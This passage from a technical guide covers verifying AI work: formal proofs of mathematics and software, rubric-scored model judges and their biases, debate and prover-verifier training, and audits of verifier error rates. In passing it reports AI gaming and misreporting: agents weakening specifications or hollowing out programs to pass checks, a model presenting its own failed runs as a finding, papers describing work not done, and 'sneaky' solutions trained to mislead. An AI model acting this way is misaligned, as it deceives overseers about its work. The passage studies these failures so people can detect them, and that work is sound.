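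The layout of the material affects how many mistakes reviewers find. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the software company Succinct verified the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The team found most of the problems only after it built a tool for auditing the formal statements, and it recommends building one early. In one case, a mistake in the part that people had to take on trust weakened a theorem. Claude had proved the stronger version anyway, but the kernel would have accepted a proof of the weaker one.

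Reviewers also need to control who can change a specification after they have approved it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how AI agents proved 22 theorems about part of liblzma, a widely used compression library, over 1,595 sessions. People kept authority over the specifications. Without that rule, an agent that couldn't prove a theorem might replace it with an easier one.

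### Testing the specification

A quick way to test a specification is to try it on outputs known to be right or wrong. The first sorting specification above would fail, because it accepts an empty list as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2].

Silva and colleagues automated a more thorough test. They worked with Dafny, a programming language in which the author states what a method (a small program) requires of its input and guarantees about its output, and an automatic solver checks the code against that. If Q(x, y) means that the specification allows output y for input x, then the set of allowed outputs is

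A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

They call a specification strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every valid input x, and weak if A(x) contains more than one output for some valid input. The sorting specification that requires only ascending order is weak, and the repaired one is strong.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool DafnyCert uses Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that two runs of the method on the same input must give equal results. If the proof fails, the tool makes small changes to the method's code and keeps the altered versions that still pass verification. It then runs these and the original on the same inputs. A single difference in output proves that the specification is weak, and anyone can confirm the difference by rerunning the two programs.

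One method in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. A benchmark had labelled the method's specification strong, but the specification required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the calculation with "return 0", and the altered program still passed. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462 and the altered one returned 0.

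Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 methods and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. In the larger of their two benchmarks, 70% of the specifications labelled strong in single-method files were actually weak. People had labelled the smaller benchmark by hand and got 20 of its 218 labels wrong, 19 of them by calling a weak specification strong. Reviewers evidently find it hard to notice what a specification leaves out, so it makes sense to test specifications as well as read them.

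A weak specification isn't always a mistake, because some tasks, such as finding any route between two stations, have several right answers. A strong specification can also be wrong. For example, requiring a program to sort its input in descending order allows exactly one output, which is wrong if the user wanted ascending order.

### Listing the assumptions

A proof may also depend on claims that nobody has proved. In Lean, an author can temporarily fill a gap with the word "sorry", or declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. As the Ethereum Foundation explains in a review of Lean proofs about a system called SP1, a theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on, directly or through other theorems. If one axiom is contradictory, every statement becomes provable, including false ones.

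Lean's command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any leftover "sorry". Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only those. The SP1 proofs add four more. One is that a particular channel between a simulated computer chip and its host is switched off. This assumption is harmless if the real system doesn't use the channel, but only someone who knows the system can confirm that.

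### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. The published version is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalize the proof, which mathematicians expected to take years.

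Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days in August 2026. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses, and produced about six billion tokens. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so that each could see what to prove next. People guided them only with occasional instructions about priorities. Buzzard said that the proof assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He also said, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The theorem was already known, and the advance was in checking it.

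The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, has a much longer proof. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into Lean in 24 days.

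The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 places required a noteworthy departure from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found the most substantial problem in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They proved that theorem by another route, and the classification still holds. The statement of the classification needs more careful reading than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it defines 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and an error in any definition would change the theorem's meaning.

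AI systems also produced new results together with their formal proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative reviewed the code independently and said the next day that they were confident the proof was correct.

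| Result | Earlier proof | Lean code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million lines | 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | 43.1 million lines | 24 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | None | 17 million lines | About six weeks |

Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that its AI tools had helped solve part of another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Business Today, that effort involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million.

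A kernel can confirm a new result long before anyone understands it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), that he accepted the Riemann proof as true but did not yet understand it. He expects that a proof that passes the computer's check will very probably satisfy him too, once he has worked through it.

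### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software rarely comes with a statement as short and clear as Fermat's. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must write down how an application should behave before anyone can verify it. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem avoided most of this work by reusing existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

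The tests were fuzz tests, which feed random data to a library and look for crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the method turns each one into a proof:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V chips. It adds checks that turn an invalid use of memory into a crash.
2. Another program combines this with formal models of the chip and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
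3. Claude writes a proof of the statement, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched program.

Claude could have cheated in the last step by rewriting a program so that it did nothing and therefore never crashed. To discourage this, the developers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited the changes.

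Claude proved the property for 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

Each proof covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. It shows that the program ends normally, without invalid memory use or a failed internal check, whatever the modelled version of Linux returns and however it arranges the memory. Some fuzz tests also check, for instance, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and the proof then covers that too. The programs run one task at a time on RISC-V chips. Most laptops and phones have other chips and so run different machine code, which these proofs don't cover.

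The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to write and 20 to verify. Claude's proofs make verification depend far less on expert labour, but most of them establish less than seL4's did. The seL4 proof showed that the system does what its specification says, whereas a proof that an image library never crashes would hold even if the library turned every photograph into a black square. The project went further in at least one case. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard.

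A proof based on a fuzz test also covers only the ways in which that test uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in chunks. It should never copy more bytes than remain, but by mistake it compares each request with the total size of the data. Suppose a program asks for 40 bytes at a time from a 64-byte file:

| Call | Bytes requested | Bytes remaining | Bytes copied |
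|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 40 |

The second read copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data, which could expose private information. The fuzz test opens the file, reads once and closes it, so the proof that this test never crashes is correct even though the library has a serious bug. The library is invented, so the example doesn't show how many of the 123 real libraries have similar faults.

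Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with a program that can make any legal sequence of calls to a library. The calls must be legal because reading from a file before opening it, for example, may crash even a correct library. AI agents extract the rules for legal calls from the library's code and documentation. These rules are also a specification, and a rule that is too strict would hide real bugs. The team has checked such programs for 29 libraries by hand and published them as challenges for AI provers. These programs are harder to prove because the proof must cover call sequences of any length.

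### Keeping proofs working

A proof applies to one version of a program, so when developers change the code, they have to repair the proof or write a new one. With Anthropic and Theorem's method, even a new compiler could require this, because the proofs are about the compiled machine code.

A proof can also stop working when the prover is updated, even if the code stays the same. Seven years before writing *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Quentin Ochem of the software company AdaCore proved some memory operations correct in SPARK, a language whose prover searches for much of the proof itself. Newer provers search differently, and the latest one no longer finds the proof. This is a false rejection, since the code is still correct. Ochem estimated that it would take several days to find the failed checks, allow the prover more time, and add hints where it gets stuck.

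He gave the job to an AI agent instead. He found this effective partly because the code already contained its specifications and much of the reasoning behind the proof. Such repairs suit an AI agent because the prover checks the result. However, an agent could remove the error messages by weakening the specification or adding an assumption, so a reviewer should confirm that it has done neither before accepting the proof.

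## Scoring against written criteria with a model as judge

For outputs such as medical advice and reports, developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and a model judge scores the output against it. They use rubrics here because no test suite can decide whether medical advice is good, and nobody has a formal specification of a clear report. People still have to choose the criteria and their weights, and the judge can misapply them.

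### Writing and scoring a rubric

Suppose someone asks a chatbot: "My father is 70 and takes warfarin. He hit his head yesterday and now has a headache. Can he take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows clotting, so a blow to the head can cause dangerous bleeding inside the skull, and ibuprofen adds to the risk. An invented rubric for the reply might have these five criteria, the last of which takes points away:

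| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the father to get emergency care today | 10 | Yes | No |
| Advises against ibuprofen | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the risk of bleeding inside the skull | 5 | No | Yes |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | 3 | No | Yes |
| Tells him he can wait at home if he feels well | −8 | No | No |
| Total | | 17 | 15 |

The score is the total divided by the 25 points available, so A gets 68% and B gets 60%. If B had also told the father to wait at home, its score would have dropped to 7/25, or 28%.

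"Gives safe advice" would be a poor criterion, because readers could disagree about what it includes. The weights are harder to get right. B scores almost as well as A despite leaving out the most important instruction, because three lesser merits make up for it. One solution is to make some criteria compulsory. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, where a submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the benchmark's main measure.

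For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 doctors wrote weighted rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total. Each criterion was worth between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1 decided which ones a reply met. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%.

Rubrics can also provide the reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had a language model write a rubric for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. They trained a small model on the resulting scores. On HealthBench it did up to about 30% better, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. The best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark instead of adding up weighted scores, which suggests that the criteria helped more than the weighting did. Fixed weights are easier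 to inspect, though. With either method, any gap in a rubric leaves room for reward hacking.

### How far the scores agree with experts

Model judges can match experts on narrow criteria. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench with those of doctors who had marked the same replies. In five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors more closely than the average doctor agreed with the other doctors.

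People agree with a model judge less often when the criteria call for expert judgment. In a 2026 test reported by Inc. Russia, Carnegie Mellon researchers gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 resulting papers four times against strict criteria. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but they agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

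Astra was both the judge and one of the nine contestants, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed its check for scientific integrity. The result may be fair, but it would be easier to trust if the judge hadn't been competing.

Most of the papers that failed the integrity check described work that the system hadn't done. A judge that sees only the finished text can easily miss this. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a similar problem in a study of 936 AI agents that each produced a piece of research. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. A judge of technical work should therefore be able to run the files behind it.

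A total score can be misleading even when each criterion is scored accurately. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI normally gives its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up with newer models, reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

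Work can score 65% and still be unacceptable, perhaps partly because the models met the easier criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An experiment like this could earn points for its design and clear write-up and still be useless. A rubric score is therefore better for tracking progress than for deciding whether to accept a piece of work, unless experts have tested a pass mark for the rubric.

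### Known biases

Judges that compare two answers can favour the one in a particular position. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie.

Judges also tend to favour longer answers. Yann Dubois and colleagues measured this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by asking one model to answer the same questions concisely or at length. Its win rate against a fixed opponent ranged from 23% to 64%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42% to 52%. Such a correction can go too far when the longer answer is better because it contains more useful information.

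The third common bias is that models favor their own work, which is a serious problem when a model decides whether its own work is finished. Tests on stored examples can hide this bias. *Self-attribution bias*, a forum post, compares how well models judge code from a fixed collection and code they have just written. The models' AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.99 on the fixed collection and 0.89 on their own new code. The bias was weaker when one model judged another's output. This is another reason to use a judge from a different model family, and developers should also test the judge on the kind of output it will actually receive.

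### Using the probabilities behind a score

Judges that give whole-number marks often produce ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents complete by typing commands into a computer. The paper's method gets a finer score from the same judge without any training.

Before a language model writes a mark, it assigns a probability to each possible token. An ordinary judge reports only the likeliest mark. Kwok and colleagues multiply each mark by its probability and add up the results. Take two outputs whose likeliest mark is 15 out of 20:

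| Output | Probability of 14 | Probability of 15 | Probability of 16 | Likeliest mark | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 15 | 15.1 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 15 | 14.8 |

The first output's expected score is 14 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.50 + 16 × 0.30 = 15.1. The second's is 14 × 0.35 + 15 × 0.50 + 16 × 0.15 = 14.8. An ordinary judge would give both outputs 15, but the first has the higher expected score.

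The full method also averages over several criteria and repeated runs:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

Here x is the task and τ is the output, usually a record of everything an agent did. C is the number of criteria and K is the number of times the judge scores each one. The last sum runs over the possible marks v_g, where p is the probability of each mark and φ is its numerical value. In practice the judge writes letters instead of numbers, so that each mark is a single token.

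Kwok and colleagues measured how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt at a Terminal-Bench task above a failed one. They varied the three parts of the method in separate experiments:

- Moving from the coarsest scale to one with 20 marks raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Scoring 16 times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Repetition averages out random variation but can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.
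- Splitting "correct" into three criteria raised it to 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for any one of them alone. The criteria were whether the agent met all the requirements, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure.

One example shows both the benefit and the cost of breaking ties. Two agents had rewritten a slow database query to run faster, but only one had properly checked that the new query gave the same results. In 100 repetitions, a judge using a five-point scale scored the right attempt higher 12 times, the wrong one higher 0 times, and tied them 88 times. Expected scores on a 20-point scale were higher for the right attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. Settling the five-point judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities behind the expected scores contained useful information.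 But the five-point judge never scored the wrong attempt higher, so someone who can send ties to a human reviewer might reasonably keep it.

The method needs access to the probabilities, which several leading models don't provide. Kwok and colleagues work around this by having such a model write its reasoning and passing that to a second model whose probabilities are available. GPT-5.5 picked the right attempt 74.9% of the time using its own whole-number marks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplied the score, accuracy rose to 80.1%.

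### Choosing among many candidates

Comparing every pair of 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues use a shorter tournament:

1. The program arranges the candidates in a random circle, and the judge compares each one with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias cancels out on average.
2. The few candidates with the best results, called pivots, go through to the next round.
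3. The judge compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. The candidate with the best average result wins.

With 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes at most 20 + 3 × 17 + 3 = 74 comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, and the candidate chosen by the three-pivot tournament 66.2%. Comparing every pair raised the success rate only to 67.4%.

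The tournament doesn't count simple wins and losses. The program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and gives candidate i this share of a win over candidate j:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

For the two outputs above, the rescaled scores are about 0.742 and 0.726, so the first gets 0.504 of a win and the second 0.496. A near-tie therefore has almost no effect on the ranking. The largest possible gap gives the higher-scoring output only 0.73 of a win.

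The gains on coding tasks were modest. On the current version of Terminal-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among three attempts, each from a different model, and reached 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1%, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, scores 76.8% on its own, so the judge added 1.4 points. The benchmark's own tests misclassify a much larger share of patches than that.

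In the medical test, MedAgentBench, agents retrieve information and carry out tasks in simulated patient records. Choosing among five attempts raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

For robotics, the judge compared 500 pairs of videos to decide which robot had made more progress on the same instruction. It was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% when the same model gave whole-number marks and 81.4% for the best model trained specifically on robot data. Almost all of its lead over the trained model came from scoring each pair eight times, since the new method reached 81.5% with one scoring run.

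Kwok and colleagues also suggest using the score to monitor an agent's progress while it works. On Terminal-Bench, the scores of successful attempts rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.85 between score and steps taken. But the correlation for failed attempts was 0.77, so a rising score is weak evidence that an agent will succeed.

### Turning labelled examples into code

A model judge costs money every time it runs, and its verdicts can vary. AutoPyVerifier, the tool by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that builds Python checks from labelled outputs, moves most of the model's work to the preparation stage. Its search has four steps:

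1. A language model reads the task and some labelled outputs, then writes several small sets of checks. An output normally has to pass every check in a set.
2. The program runs each set on the labelled outputs and records which ones it wrongly accepts or rejects.
3. The model examines some of these errors, looking for loopholes and for checks that are too strict, and writes up to three revised sets.
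4. The program chooses the next set to revise and repeats the process, for 20 rounds in total. It favours sets that are accurate, small and not yet much explored.

The final sets contained one to six checks. Format checks were the most common, and the search also added checks that the parts of an output agreed with one another. The checks still rely partly on a language model, which first extracts items such as the final answer, and an extraction mistake can cause a wrong verdict.

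Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report large improvements in F1, which measures how well the checks' verdicts match the labels. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.4's checks rose from 38.8 to 80.1 out of 100. The published figures fit an F1 averaged over correct and wrong outputs. On that measure, a verifier that rejected every answer would also score 38.8, so the initial checks were probably useless. The final scores are probably too high, since they appear to come from the same examples that guided the search.

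Tests on another model's outputs are more informative, and the results were mixed. On tasks that require a series of function calls, the score for the checks written by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 96.4 to 74.3. The score for GPT-5.4's checks fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than the checks its search started from. Anyone who uses this method should keep some labelled outputs out of the search and test the checks again whenever the generator changes.

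The checks can still help a generator correct its own drafts. When GPT-4.1 could run them before answering, its accuracy on a test of following detailed instructions rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. On the function-call tasks it rose by only 1.6 points.

### When the judge is weaker than the generator

A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the generator. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved results on Terminal-Bench by choosing among GPT-5.5's attempts. But a weaker judge may miss subtle errors, and researchers have tried several ways to help it.

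The simplest way to help a judge is to provide a written critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. Nat McAleese and colleagues extended the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

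Critiques help only if someone acts on them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a 2026 experiment in which AI agents spent up to six days on research questions from two unpublished papers. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and the experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

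The AI reviewers also underestimated how serious the flaws were. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agent's own reviews of one paper mostly recommended a "weak reject", while the experts rejected it outright. The agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient review tool. The experiment covered only two papers, so it can't show how common these problems are, but it suggests treating a critique as a list of possible flaws and leaving the verdict to another judge.

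In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which adds an opponent. Two models argue for different answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent can attack it.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story, but the judges had to answer questions about it without seeing the full text. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. But these judges lacked information rather than ability, and the debaters could quote the story to them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*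 (2024). Debate again helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone when judge and debaters had the same information.

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw with a reasonable amount of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, sets out rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in estimating the parts of an argument don't change the conclusion much. Arguments with many interdependent steps may not meet that condition.

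A third approach trains the generator to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school-level mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They rewarded a strong model when a small verifier gave high scores to its correct solutions in a "helpful" role or its wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. They then retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones and repeated the process.

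Over the rounds, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small verifier had taken part in training. But the helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only to get the right answer. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The method needs an answer key during training, and it is uncertain how well the gains in clarity would carry over to tasks without one.

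Developers can also train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments and hope that it learns the intended task without copying the errors. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a larger model on a small model's judgments of which of two chat replies was better. Anthropic scored each training method by how much it closed the gap between the small model's performance and the larger model's full ability. Two human researchers devised methods that closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 found a method that closed 97% after five more days.

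The best method also closed 94% of the gap on checking mathematics, but only 47% on code. Those experiments used models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the score improved by half a point, which was not statistically significant.

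## Measuring a verifier's errors and acting on its verdicts

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. How reliable its verdicts are depends on how often the generator is right. The table shows results for 1,000 outputs from a generator that is right 20% of the time, and for another 1,000 on harder problems, where the generator is right 2% of the time.

| | 20% correct | 2% correct |
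|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Total accepted | 260 | 116 |
| Precision | 69% | 16% |

The verifier's error rates are the same in both columns, but about five in six of the outputs it accepts on the hard problems are wrong. To reach 90% precision there, it would have to accept no more than 2 of the 980 wrong outputs, a false acceptance rate of 0.2%.

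### Auditing a verifier

An audit compares a verifier's verdicts on a sample of outputs with labels from people or from a stricter check, such as a formal proof. The sample should come from the outputs the verifier will handle in use. People should label each output before they see the verifier's verdict, so that it can't influence them.

The sample needs many wrong outputs, because false acceptances can occur only on those. If the true false acceptance rate is 10%, an estimate will usually fall between 4% and 16% with 100 wrong outputs, and between 8% and 12% with 1,000.

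Auditors can save effort by labelling equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs, but they then have to weight the results by the size of each group. In the first column above, the verifier accepts 260 outputs and rejects 740. An auditor who labels 100 of each will find about 31 wrong outputs among the accepted ones and 97 among the rejected ones. Without weighting, the false acceptance rate appears to be 31 out of 128, or 24%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 80 wrong outputs accepted and 720 rejected, so the true rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%.

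A random sample may contain few subtle errors, so auditors add hard negatives, which are wrong outputs that closely resemble correct ones. They can plant an error in a correct output, collect nearly correct outputs from a strong generator, or save wrong outputs that an earlier version of the verifier accepted. Auditors should report these results separately, because they show what kinds of error the verifier misses but not how often it errs in ordinary use.

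Hidden items with known answers test the human labellers too, as they did in the DeepFact study. Known cases also help estimate how much a verifier misses. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of past agent evaluations for cheating and had people confirm every successful case it reported. That step removes false alarms but can't show how many cases the search missed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its cheating monitor against examples that people had found by hand. It still treats its published rates as lower bounds, which makes sense because the examples people find by hand are probably the more obvious ones.

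An audit goes out of date when the generator changes, because the verifier's error rates can change as well as its precision. Symbolic matchers, for instance, rejected correct mathematical answers more often when the answers came from stronger models. Each new generator therefore requires a new labelled sample of its outputs.

### Agreement beyond chance

Audits often report how frequently the verifier agrees with the human labels. The verifier in the table agrees with them on 90% of outputs in both columns. In the second column, however, a verifier that rejected everything would agree 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

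κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The other term, pₑ, is the agreement to expect if the verifier and the labellers gave their verdicts independently, each accepting at their usual rate. In the first column the verifier accepts 26% of outputs and the labellers 20%, so:

- pₑ = 0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.644
- κ = (0.900 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.72

The same calculation for the second column gives 0.24, and the verifier that rejects everything gets 0. Kappa is good for comparing a verifier with a second human labeller on the same outputs, but it works poorly for comparing results across samples, because the same verifier got 0.72 on one sample and 0.24 on the other. An audit should report both error rates alongside kappa.

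### Trying again until something passes

A developer who gets a rejected output can ask the generator for another. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a given problem is correct, a the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and b its false acceptance rate on that problem. Each attempt ends in one of three ways. It is correct and accepted, with probability pa, or wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)b, or else the verifier rejects it and the process starts again with the same odds. The chance that the first accepted attempt is correct is therefore

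precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Precision doesn't depend on the number of attempts, which doesn't appear in the formula. With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, precision is 0.18/0.26, or 69%, whether the verifier accepts the first attempt or the hundredth. More attempts raise only the chance of getting an accepted answer, from 26% with one attempt to 95% with ten.

Over a set of problems of mixed difficulty, precision falls. The generator soon gets an acceptance on the easy problems, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where more of the accepted answers are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, modelled this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the HumanEval programming tasks. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and each attempt at them succeeds 87% of the time. On the rest, 13% of attempts succeed. The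 tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following results:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct program accepted | Tasks with a wrong program accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 79% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 76% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 72% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to add a wrong program than a correct one. Lu and colleagues' rule that accuracy approaches the verifier's precision with repeated retries is exact only when every problem is equally hard.

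Stroebl and colleagues also ran the experiment on real programs, with HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the larger EvalPlus suites as the standard of correctness. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. Several of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, all four models in that comparison did best with five or fewer attempts. Outperforming that ceiling requires a stricter verifier rather than more attempts. These models are now old, and HumanEval's tests are unusually thin.

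Best-of-N selection has the same limit when the verifier only accepts or rejects. In the first example, choosing at random among the accepted candidates gives a correct one 69% of the time, however many candidates there are. A finer score helps only if wrong outputs are rarer among the highest-scoring outputs than among all accepted outputs. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment with school mathematics, adding candidates helped up to about 400, after which results got worse.

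### Combining verifiers whose errors overlap

A second verifier can raise precision, provided it makes different mistakes. In the running example, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 0.9/0.1, or 9. With 20% of outputs correct, the odds start at 1 to 4. One acceptance raises them to 9 to 4 (69%), and another from an independent verifier raises them to 81 to 4 (95%). If the second verifier instead accepts 60% of the wrong outputs that the first accepted, precision rises only to 77%.

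Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 open judges and reward models. These differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a correct answer, so weighting them equally lost much of the benefit of the better ones. Weights fitted to a full set of labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. When only 1% of the data was labeled, accuracy fell by about 20% on average.

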